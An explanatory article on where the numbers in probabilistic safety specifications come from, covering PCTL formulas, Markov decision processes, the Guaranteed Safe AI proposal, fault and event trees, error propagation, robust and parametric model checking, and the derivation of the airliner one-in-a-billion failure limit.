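# Where the numbers in probabilistic safety specifications come from and how wrong they can be

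## What a probabilistic safety specification is and which numbers it contains

A probabilistic safety specification is a formal rule that limits the probability of a defined harm, or the expected loss from it. Such rules are used where accidents can be made rare but not eliminated. Jet engines and nuclear reactors must meet standards of this kind, and in 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed requiring them for advanced AI systems too.

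Because the rule includes a number, the developer has to set out the assumptions behind the calculated risk. A regulator, or anyone else, can then dispute those assumptions and compare the result with the level of risk that society accepts. But even a short rule uses several numbers from very different sources, and a figure from decades of accident records enters the calculation in the same way as an engineer's guess.

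### From a sentence to a formula

Take a delivery drone and the rule that the probability of a crash within an hour is at most one in a million. Probabilistic temporal logic is a notation for statements about how likely something is and by when it happens. In it, the rule looks like this:

`P<=0.000001 [ F<=60 "crash" ]`

The notation comes from PRISM, a program that checks such rules, and PRISM's *The P operator* explains most of the symbols. `P` stands for probability. The `<=0.000001` after it is the risk limit, the highest probability of harm that the specification allows. The square brackets hold the event whose probability is being limited. `F`, short for "future", means "eventually", so the event occurs if the drone crashes at some point in the flight. The `<=60` attached to `F` counts only crashes within the first 60 steps, which is an hour if one step is a minute. `"crash"` is a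 label for every state of the drone that counts as a crash, and somebody has to define those states, for example by deciding whether a hard landing is included.

The formula contains two numbers, the limit and the hour. It doesn't contain the actual probability of a crash, which has to come from a model of the drone. If the engineer replaces the limit with a question mark, PRISM returns the probability it calculates from the model instead of a yes or no.

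The best-known logic of this kind is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to attempts in the 1980s to prove that algorithms which flip coins work correctly, and says PCTL came soon after, motivated partly by the reliability of computer networks. Safety engineers now use PCTL to calculate how likely dangerous failures are. Their formulas are usually about as simple as the one above, and they spend most of their effort on the model.

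### The model behind the formula

A Markov decision process is the usual model for a system that makes choices. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and, for each action, the probabilities of the next states and the costs. Suppose the drone decides every minute whether to fly over open fields or between buildings. Its chance of crashing in that minute is one in 100 million over the fields and three in 100 million between the buildings.

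For probabilities this small, adding them up is accurate enough. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A policy of staying over the fields for the full hour gives 60 in 100 million, or 0.6 in a million, which meets the limit. Flying between buildings for the full hour gives 1.8 in a million, which exceeds it. Spending 20 minutes between buildings and 40 over fields gives exactly the limit of one in a million.

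PRISM treats the formula as true of a Markov decision process only if it holds under every policy, so the drone as described fails. The engineer can forbid the shortcut or ask for a policy that satisfies the rule. In robotics, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a clear shift towards the second approach, in which the engineer writes the specification first and the software finds a policy that satisfies it.

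### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal for AI on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave, including the probabilities of events. The safety specification states which effects on that modelled world are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification and must produce evidence that others can audit, ideally a proof. Together they yield a guarantee, which is a proved or calculated statement that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

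The proposal requires a world model because harm depends on what a system's outputs cause, and without such a model a verifier can only check how the outputs relate to the inputs. The proposal also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible.

An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols, with π for the AI system's policy and *m* for the world model. Given a state and an action, *m* returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. For the drone, that value could be the probability of a crash within the hour. The verifier computes or estimates the value, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set".

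For the drone, the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.000001. This set alone determines the risk limit, and the definition doesn't specify who chooses the set.

The description of the world model also allows a set of distributions for each action, where a Markov decision process gives only one. With a set, the modeller can say that a probability lies between two values, or list what might happen without giving probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such a list for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The verifier then has to check the specification against every behaviour on the list. This avoids inventing probabilities that nobody knows, but it gives a more pessimistic answer.

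The definition has one sentence on where the numbers should come from: the specification encodes "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The paper also ranks eight levels of specification, from none at all, through rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, up to a complete encoding of everything people might want. This ranking concerns how to express a harm, so it would not help a committee decide whether to accept one crash in a hundred thousand hours or only one in a million.

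David Dalrymple was aware of the gap. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), his plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, he promised to fund two to four social-science teams whose work would include setting acceptable risk thresholds. In May 2026, Ammann's rewritten plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still listed among the programme's unsolved problems how to make choices about acceptable risk legitimate to the people they affect, and how to combine the preferences of people who are themselves unsure of them. By then the programme had also moved from building a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper" to concentrating on tools for modelling and verification, partly because timely international agreement on the gatekeeper looked less likely than before.

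The most capable models were also not close to having guarantees this strong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how such systems behave.

### Limits, probabilities and weights

The drone rule has a risk limit, one in a million, and relies on event probabilities, the one and three in 100 million per minute. Many specifications need hazard weights as well, because harms differ in kind. A rule about crashes ignores a drone that keeps dropping parcels into people's gardens. An engineer could write a separate rule for each harm. The alternative is to give each harm a hazard weight, the number that says how much it counts against other harms and costs, and to limit the expected total:

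`R{"harm"}<=2 [ C<=60 ]`

`R` stands for the expected amount of the quantity named in the braces, and `C<=60`, as PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains, accumulates it over the first 60 steps. Suppose a crash is given a weight of 1,000,000 and a dropped parcel a weight of 100. If the drone crashes with probability one in a million per hour and drops a parcel with probability one in 200, the expected harm is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the drone passes. If the weight of a dropped parcel is raised to 300, the expected harm becomes 2.5 and the drone fails, although nothing about the drone or its surroundings has changed. Multiplying both weights and the ceiling by ten would leave every verdict the same, because only their ratios matter.

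An event probability is an estimate, so it can be wrong. If the model's estimate of the chance of a crash is one in 100 million per minute and a fleet flies a billion minutes, there should be about ten crashes. A hundred crashes would show that the estimate was far too low. Such estimates are tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

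A risk limit can't be tested this way, because it isn't a prediction of how many crashes there will be. No number of crashes can show that one in a million was the wrong limit. It can be wrong only relative to what people want. If the public knew the facts, it might accept ten times the risk for quicker deliveries, or refuse even a tenth of it. Likewise, a weight that counts one crash as equal to 10,000 dropped parcels is wrong only if the people concerned would trade the two differently.

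*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on AI risk in much the same way. It has analysts estimate how likely a scenario is and how bad it would be, and leaves the subjective question of how much risk to tolerate to policymakers and democratic deliberation.

In practice, weights are not completely separate from factual claims. What people want depends on what they believe, and some of what they believe will be false. The claim that a weight reflects how the public trades off two harms is also a factual claim, which a survey could refute. Misspecification means a difference between a number or assumption in the model and the truth, or between a weight and what people want. How much damage a misspecification does depends on sensitivity, which is how much the result changes when one input changes.

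### Where the numbers come from

There are roughly six sources.

- Policy: a regulator, standards body or company decides on a figure, as with the "safety integrity levels" in technical standards, which fix acceptable probabilities or rates of failure for safety-critical equipment.
- Data: analysts count how often something has happened, or fit a model to records, as one team did with clinical data on how diabetes patients use their insulin pumps.
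- Expert elicitation: people who know the subject state probabilities under a structured procedure.
- Hand tuning: designers try a value, watch what the system does in simulation, and adjust the value until they like the behaviour.
- Learning from behaviour: an algorithm infers weights from what people do or choose, although Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data fit more than one set of preferences, however much of it there is.
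- Guessing: somebody needs a value to make the calculation run and writes down one that seems reasonable.

Risk limits come mostly from policy, event probabilities from data or experts, and hazard weights from tuning or learning. Guesses can turn up anywhere.

### Fault trees and event trees

Data are scarcest for the worst accidents. An operator whose drones crash once per million flight hours would have to fly about a million hours to see one crash. So engineers break the accident down into smaller events that are common enough to count, or at least familiar enough for an expert to judge, and calculate the accident's probability from the probabilities of those events. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and it relies on two kinds of diagram.

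A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how the analyst names an undesired state, the "top event", and then looks for all the realistic ways it could come about, including human and software errors. The causes are joined by logic gates, which show whether all of them must occur (an AND gate) or at least one (an OR gate).

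Suppose the drone crashes if its battery fails or if both of its motor controllers fail. The battery fails with probability 0.5 in a million per hour, and each controller with probability one in 10,000. If the controllers fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives one in 100 million. The OR gate then adds the battery's probability, for a total of 0.51 in a million. But if every fault that stops one controller also stops the other, the pair fails once in 10,000 hours and the second controller adds no protection. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

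An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, a challenge to the plant's operation, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Event tree* describes. Every path ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the main pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup pump fails one time in 20. The path on which everything fails has a frequency of once in 2 million years. Analysts often use a fault tree to find the failure probability at each branching point. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage, over all the initiating events they have thought of. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* calls this sum the core damage frequency. A second level of analysis continues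 from there to accidents that release radioactivity.

Both kinds of tree can include operators' mistakes as events with their own probabilities. Software that chooses a new action every second, based on the result of the last one, is much harder to represent this way, so engineers generally use a Markov decision process instead.

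## How an error in one number changes a guarantee

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy road 1,000 times, with a car approaching each time. The robot fails to notice the car with probability 0.001, and the driver then fails to brake with probability 0.01. The chance of a crash on one crossing is the product of the two, 0.00001. The chance of at least one crash in 1,000 crossings is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 0.995%. If the risk limit is 1%, the robot passes.

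It passes by a very small margin. With a miss probability of 0.00101 instead of 0.001, the crash probability is 1.005% and the robot fails. If either input is twice its estimate, the crash probability is 1.98%, and if both are, it is 3.9%. Errors of this size are normal in estimates of rare events. A tester who sees three misses in 3,000 cars will estimate 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.003.

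### Which inputs matter most

The robot's two inputs matter equally, since doubling either one doubles the risk. In larger models, some errors greatly affect the result and others don't affect it at all. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle that collects a package and drives it to a warehouse, in an area with five kinds of terrain. On each terrain the vehicle may slip and fail to move. The average trip is 25.51 steps when calculated from rough estimates of the slipping probabilities, based on 12 to 60 trials per terrain, and 21.62 steps when calculated from the true probabilities.

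Badings and colleagues measure sensitivity with partial derivatives, which are the rates at which the result changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In their vehicle example, the largest derivative is 22.96, for the probability of slipping on one terrain, so raising that probability by 0.01 adds about 0.23 steps to the trip. Another terrain has a derivative of zero because the vehicle's route never touches it, so the large error in its estimated slipping probability (0.63 instead of the true 0.45) doesn't affect the result.

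The input that the result is most sensitive to isn't always the one most worth measuring again. The terrain with the largest derivative already had 60 trials, and its estimate was close to the true value. An extra trial tightened the result most on a terrain with only 12 trials, where the estimate was 0.50 and the true value was 0.25.

### Failures that happen together

Multiplying the robot's two probabilities gives the right answer only if 0.01 is the drivers' failure rate on the crossings where the robot has missed the car. Testers are more likely to measure the drivers' failure rate over all crossings, which can be different.

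Suppose one crossing in ten takes place at night. By day, the robot misses a car with probability 0.0005 and the driver fails to brake with probability 0.005. At night, the figures are 0.0055 and 0.055, because the robot's camera and the driver both see less. The averages over all crossings are still 0.001 and 0.01, so a tester who checks each input separately will find nothing wrong. But the crash probability is now 2.5 in a million by day and 302.5 in a million at night. The average is 32.5 in a million, 3.25 times the original figure. Over 1,000 crossings, the risk is 3.2%, more than three times the limit.

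An engineer could repair the model by replacing 0.01 with 0.0325, which is how often drivers fail to brake when the robot has missed them. A better repair would be to model day and night as separate states. This would show that 93% of the risk comes from night crossings, and that a robot that crossed only by day would have a risk of about 0.25% over 1,000 crossings.

The two averages could be the same even if the driver failed every time the robot missed the car, as in the case where the drone's two controllers always stop together. The risk per crossing would then be one in 1,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

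Dalrymple and colleagues suggest multiplying failure rates in this way for a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, and for a set of AI models that screen inputs for malicious requests. They require the failures to be independent, but that needs its own evidence, because models trained on similar data may well miss the same requests.

### How errors build up over many steps

The errors so far have been in two numbers that each apply once per crossing. A model of a moving robot contains thousands of transition probabilities, and the robot makes some of those transitions many times a minute. It therefore helps to know how far off the final answer can be if the probability at every step is slightly wrong.

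Suppose that at each step, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability. If we run the model and the real robot from the same state and match their random outcomes as closely as possible, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore go through the same states for all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*, and in that case either both crash or neither does. So the model's probability of a crash within *n* steps differs from the true one by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*.

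*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) states this result, crediting it to Bian and Abate, and gives an example in which the difference equals the bound. No smaller bound therefore holds without further assumptions.

For small errors, the bound is roughly *n* times ε. If the robot's model is wrong by one in 100,000 per crossing, the bound after 1,000 crossings is 0.00995, which is as large as the calculated risk, so the true risk could be anywhere from zero to nearly 2%. With an error of one in 1,000 per crossing, the bound is 63% and the guarantee is useless. Software that acts quickly needs an even more accurate model. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. To keep the accumulated error below 1%, each step has to be right to within about three in 10 million.

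These are worst cases, in which all the errors change the result in the same direction. Real errors may partly cancel, but an engineer who wants a guarantee has to show that they do.

The bound approaches 1 as the period grows, however small ε is. For tasks with a natural end, Spork and colleagues also give a bound of ε times the expected number of steps. If a delivery takes 200 steps on average and ε is one in 100,000, the error in the probability of success is at most 0.002, even if a few deliveries take far longer. This second bound holds only if the model and reality agree about which states make success impossible.

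That condition matters because, over unlimited time, a tiny probability has very different consequences from a probability of zero. If the robot waits at the kerb until a driver gives way, it will wait forever if the chance of that every minute is zero, but it is certain to cross eventually if the chance is one in a billion. A deadline in the specification, like the drone's limit of 60 steps, removes this problem. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) extends the analysis to models in which events can happen at any moment, although some of its bounds are well above the real error.

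### When a weight changes the decision

An error in a probability changes the calculated risk gradually, while an error in a hazard weight can have no effect or a very large one, because it affects the risk through the robot's choices.

Suppose the robot can either cross now, with a crash risk of one in 100,000, or wait for a gap. Waiting adds 1 unit of delay and cuts the risk to one in a million. For each option, the robot multiplies the crash weight by the crash probability and adds any delay, then picks the option with the lower total.

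| Crash weight | Expected cost of crossing now | Expected cost of waiting | Choice | Crash risk over 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 1.05 | Cross | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Cross | 1.0% |
| 125,000 | 1.25 | 1.125 | Wait | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 2.00 | Wait | 0.1% |

The decision changes only at a crash weight of about 111,000, where the reduction in the expected crash penalty equals the penalty for the delay. Raising the weight by 25%, from 100,000 to 125,000, crosses that point and cuts the crash risk to a tenth. Doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000, or multiplying it by eight from 125,000, doesn't change the risk.

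Each further option can add another switching point. Suppose the robot could also take a detour to a crossing with traffic lights, with a penalty of 10 units and a crash risk of one in 10 million. It would choose the detour once the weight on a crash passed 10 million, and it would always wait if the weight was between 111,000 and 10 million. Designers could therefore disagree about the weight by a factor of 90 and still build robots that make the same choice.

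This makes it hard to check a weight by adjusting it slightly. An engineer who raises the weight from 100,000 to 105,000 sees no change in the robot's behaviour and might conclude that the weight hardly matters. The engineer gets no warning from the total expected cost either, because both options have the same expected cost at the switching point. Calculating the switching points and checking how close the chosen weight is to one of them is more reliable.

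Errors in probabilities also move the switching points. If the true crash risks are both twice the estimates, the robot should start to wait at a weight of about 56,000. With a correctly chosen weight of 100,000, a robot relying on the estimates would then cross when it should wait.

### What a clean record supports

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure probability. If each trial fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For any larger *p*, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons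 who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

To support a miss probability of 0.001, the robot would have to notice 3,000 approaching cars in a row. To support a probability of 0.01 that a driver fails to brake, 300 drivers in a row would have to brake. Supporting the crash probability of one in 100,000 directly would take 300,000 crossings without a crash. Engineers break accidents into parts because testing the parts takes far fewer trials. However, combining the results this way is valid only if the parts fail independently, and a tester who measured each part separately would miss the night-time problem.

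Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. That is true only in a weak sense. A car with exactly that failure rate would get through a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, so the record supports their figure at 63% confidence. At 95% confidence it supports only three in a million. They also warn that the inference depends on conditions staying the same, and that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. (Aircraft collision avoidance has a similar difficulty with the way pilots respond to its warnings.)

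If analysts put several of these upper limits into the model in place of best estimates, the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution may lead to worse decisions later. Suppose, for example, that the robot has crossed immediately 300,000 times and waited first 30,000 times, all without a crash. The upper limits are then one in 100,000 for crossing immediately and one in 10,000 for waiting. Waiting looks ten times as dangerous only because engineers tested it less, but a robot that used these limits would never wait.

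### Ranges in place of single numbers

The simplest way to allow for error is to give each probability a range. If the engineer knows each probability for the robot only to within a factor of two, the miss probability lies between 0.0005 and 0.002 and the braking failure probability between 0.005 and 0.02. The crash probability over 1,000 crossings then lies between 0.25% and 3.9%. This range holds for every combination of values inside the input ranges, but the robot no longer meets a limit it used to meet. To meet it with the same uncertainty, the best estimate of the risk per crossing would have to be about a quarter of its current value.

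A small uncertainty in a probability can have a large effect when a process has many steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program similar to PRISM, analyses a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With a fair die and the best strategy, they win with probability 0.6314. The tutorial then lets the probability of each face vary from 5/36 to 7/36, a sixth below or above the fair value, and the probability of winning ranges from 0.4315 to 0.7961. A game lasts about 21 or 22 rounds, so a small bias in the die affects many rolls, and it changes the result much more than the players' strategy does.

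A robust Markov decision process applies this idea to a system that makes choices. Like the world models of guaranteed safe AI, it allows a set of distributions for each action, and the software looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game against an opponent called "nature", who picks the probabilities after seeing what the agent does. When the sets are intervals, nature's best move is easy to calculate. The algorithm first gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst outcome until that reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

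The resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst-case value if the true probabilities are inside the sets. On the best estimates, the robot with a crash weight of 100,000 crosses at once. But if the risk of crossing at once could be as high as four in 100,000, and waiting always cuts the risk to a tenth, the worst-case cost is 4 for crossing at once and 1.4 for waiting, so the robust policy is to wait. If the original estimates were right, waiting adds 0.1 units to the expected cost of each crossing.

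The result can be far more cautious when the ranges ignore dependence. To cover both day and night, the robot's intervals would have to run from 0.0005 to 0.0055 for a miss and from 0.005 to 0.055 for a braking failure. In the worst case, every crossing is then at night, and the risk over 1,000 crossings is 26%, while the true risk is 3.2%. Most software assumes this kind of independence because it keeps the calculation manageable. Suilen and colleagues report that a policy can be evaluated in a reasonable amount of time if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently within convex sets such as intervals. If the probabilities in different states are linked, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

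*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) offers a practical compromise between precision and computing time. One test case is a simulated Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through varies with the rover's position, but at every position it depends on the same two channel reliabilities. Using 100,000 simulated runs, the usual method calculated a separate interval for each transition probability and could certify only that the rover's best policy succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.797. Schnitzer and colleagues used the same data to work out which channel reliabilities were possible, then narrowed all the intervals to match. This shrank the certified range to between 0.488 and 0.515, still at 99.9% confidence, and took 115 seconds instead of 92. A more exact version of their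 method hadn't finished after two hours.

### Confidence that survives repeated checking

Intervals calculated from data contain the true values only with a stated confidence, such as 95%, and the way engineers collect the data can invalidate that figure. Engineers usually simulate the system, calculate intervals, solve the model, and collect more data if the answer is still too imprecise. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Each interval may be valid by itself, but the decision to stop depends on the data. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work used the full error allowance again in every round, which invalidated its proofs of correctness.

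Their remedy is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the series runs, so an analyst can check the results after every sample and stop at any time. Across a set of standard test models, their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the only earlier method they knew of with a sound guarantee.

### Leaving the numbers open

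Engineers who don't know an input can also leave it as a symbol and work out which values would be acceptable, a method called parametric model checking. If *x* is the robot's miss probability and *y* is the drivers' failure rate, the robot meets its limit whenever *x* times *y* is at most about 0.00001005. If the drivers' failure rate turns out to be 0.02, the robot's miss probability has to be 0.0005 or less. Engineers can calculate the limit on *x* times *y* before anyone has measured either number, so they know what the tests have to establish.

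Real models rarely give such a short formula. Volk and colleagues found that even for a simplified board game with 90 states, the formula for the chance of winning was very large. Most tools therefore work with regions of possible values. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) counts a region as satisfying a property only if the property holds for every combination of values inside it. The software divides the space of possible values into safe regions, unsafe regions and an undecided remainder, which a careful engineer has to treat as unsafe. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that the methods now handle models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

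Sometimes the true values of the inputs differ from place to place. A company might test its robot in 50 towns and want a guarantee for the next one. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) presents a method for this situation. The method learns an interval model of each sampled environment, then puts an upper bound on the chance that the policy falls short of a stated level of performance in a new one. The user can get a higher stated level by accepting a greater chance of falling short.

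### Events missing from the model

None of these methods helps with an event that the modeller left out, because they only vary the probabilities of transitions already in the model. A missing transition has a probability of exactly zero, and widening the other ranges doesn't change that. Suilen and colleagues explain that the standard algorithms usually assume that a transition that is impossible under one choice of probabilities is impossible under all of them.

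The robot's model covers only cars. If a cyclist also hits the robot once in 50,000 crossings, the total risk is three times the calculated figure, even with both inputs accurate. Reactors and the Space Shuttle have had accidents whose causes were missing from their risk models.

A wrong number in the model doesn't make the guarantee false, because the guarantee is only that the system is safe if the model is right. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) describes the same weakness in formal specifications of the form "if the assumption holds, the system will behave". In the standard logics, a single violation of the assumption makes the whole statement true, whatever the system does afterwards. Zimmermann's version of PCTL grades violations by how persistent they are, and the statement holds only if the system's failure is no worse than the failure of the assumption. But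 an engineer still has to write down the assumption, so this doesn't help with an event that nobody thought of.

Data can sometimes expose a faulty model. In the rover study, the data may fit no possible pair of channel reliabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model's structure is wrong, since it would happen with a correct model at most once in 1,000 times. Events that never occur in the data provide no such evidence, and Kueffner and colleagues note that a finite number of samples can't rule out an unseen transition with an arbitrarily small probability. To give guarantees over unlimited time, an analyst has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, and that minimum also needs a source.

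Testing the whole robot avoids part of the problem, because every crash counts, whatever its cause. By the rule of three, 300,000 crossings without a crash would support a total risk of at most one in 100,000 per crossing from cars, cyclists and anything else on the road during the test. But the result would apply only to roads and traffic like those in the test.

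## The airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

A failure of an airliner's systems that would kill more than one person, and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both use this limit, and EASA plans to apply it to air taxis that carry passengers over cities. Only one of the four numbers used to derive the limit comes from counting accidents.

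### The derivation

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives the derivation as follows.

| Step | Result | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents from all causes in the 1970s | 4 per million hours | Data |
| Share caused by aircraft systems, taken as a tenth | 4 per 10 million hours | Rough estimate |
| Target for new aircraft | Less than 1 per 10 million hours | Policy |
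| Target divided among 100 catastrophic failure conditions | 1 per billion hours each | Round-number assumption |

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as blank cockpit displays in cloud, whatever combination of faults led to it.

The FAA's circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the limit to the British regulator that certified Concorde in the 1960s. That regulator put the rate of severe accidents at one per million hours, rather than the four in Vincent's account, and also attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. This gives a limit of one per 10 million hours. Both accounts arrive at the same limit because the target in Vincent's is four times better than the accident record, while the target in the FAA's only matches it.

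At first, the British regulator limited only the combined rate of all catastrophic failure conditions, which had to stay below one per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA adopted that figure in 1982 and has kept it since.

If an aircraft has 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions and each one just meets the limit, the total is one catastrophe per million hours. That is ten times the target and equal to the FAA's figure for severe accidents from all causes. To restore the target, regulators would have to lower the limit for each condition to one in 10 billion. The real total would be lower if many conditions were well below the limit, but the limit doesn't require that. Engineers can also double the risk permitted for a failure condition, without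 changing the aircraft, by counting it as two conditions with separate allowances.

How well the numerical limit matches the FAA's verbal definition also depends on fleet size. The FAA requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which it defines as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. The limit fits that definition for 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours, so a failure condition at the limit has a 1% chance of ever occurring. For 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the chance is 31%.

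### Severity classes

The circular sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a probability for each.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
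| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each class's limit, from minor to catastrophic, is 100 times stricter than the one before. If the limits were weights for how bad each class of failure is, one catastrophic failure would be as bad as 100 hazardous ones. But the catastrophic limit is the same for a failure that kills two people and one that kills 300.

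The boundaries between the classes are also open to argument. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic, which would have made the limit 100 times stricter for a failure that kills one passenger. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the circular, the FAA explains that it refused because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition.

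The limits are approximate because data on component failures are rarely precise. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times the stated limit, so a catastrophic failure calculated at three in a billion flight hours can pass.

Some inputs are uncertain by far more than a factor of three. The circular lists probabilities for weather and flight conditions that engineers may use without further justification. It puts the probability that pilots will need a stall warning on a flight at one in 100, based on earlier in-service observation, and at four in a million, based on a later Dutch study that the FAA sponsored. Suppose that a stall-warning system is broken on one flight in 10,000, and that a missing warning would be catastrophic. The probability of catastrophe per flight is then one in a million with the older figure, which is far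 over the limit, and 0.4 in a billion with the newer one, which is within it. For strong winds at takeoff and landing, the old and new figures differ only by a factor of two or three.

### The dispute over averaging

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a failure condition on a typical flight and divide by the length of that flight. For failures that matter only during takeoff or landing, the FAA tells them to divide by one hour instead, so that a long cruise doesn't lower the calculated rate. The European method divides by the average flight length in every case.

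MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* gives an example in which the choice matters. A system can fail only in the first 30 minutes of a flight, at a rate of 20 in a billion per hour, so the probability per flight is ten in a billion. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, dividing by flight length gives one in a billion per hour, and the system passes. On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, the result is five in a billion, and the system fails. The FAA's method gives ten in a billion for both aircraft.

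MathPages, whose author helped update the industry's handbook of safety assessment methods, objects that dividing by flight length is meant to compare aircraft by deaths per passenger mile. By that measure the European method is right. But passengers on a single flight face the same risk from this system whether they fly for two hours or ten, and the FAA's method reflects that. Arithmetic can't settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what the limit should protect.

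A second complaint concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen, such as a jammed backup valve. The chance that the valve has already jammed grows with every flight until the next inspection, so in its 2022 draft the FAA told engineers to average it over all the flights. The published formula divides the probability for one flight, without specifying which flight, by the number of flights. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* calls the result incoherent.

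Suppose the valve jams with probability one in a million per flight and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 flights. The chance that it is jammed on a given flight then averages about one in 2,000. If the unspecified flight is the last one before the inspection, the published formula gives one in a million, which is 500 times too low.

Another part of the new rule reduces this problem where one latent failure and one further failure would together cause a catastrophe. The probability of the latent failure must not exceed one in 1,000, and the remaining risk must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. But many failure conditions in the major class are also latent, and MathPages points out that engineers still depend on the averaging formula for those.

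### Why testing cannot confirm the limit

Testers would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to support a probability of one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from fault trees. For example, two independent parts that each fail about once in 30,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and 30,000 hours is a practical length for a test.

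Redundancy works less well for software, which doesn't wear out. Its faults are mistakes present from the start that cause a failure when a particular input triggers them. A second copy of the program contains the same mistakes and fails on the same input.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined three ways of showing that software is reliable enough. The simplest is to run the finished program and wait for it to fail. For a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that the expected wait would be over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

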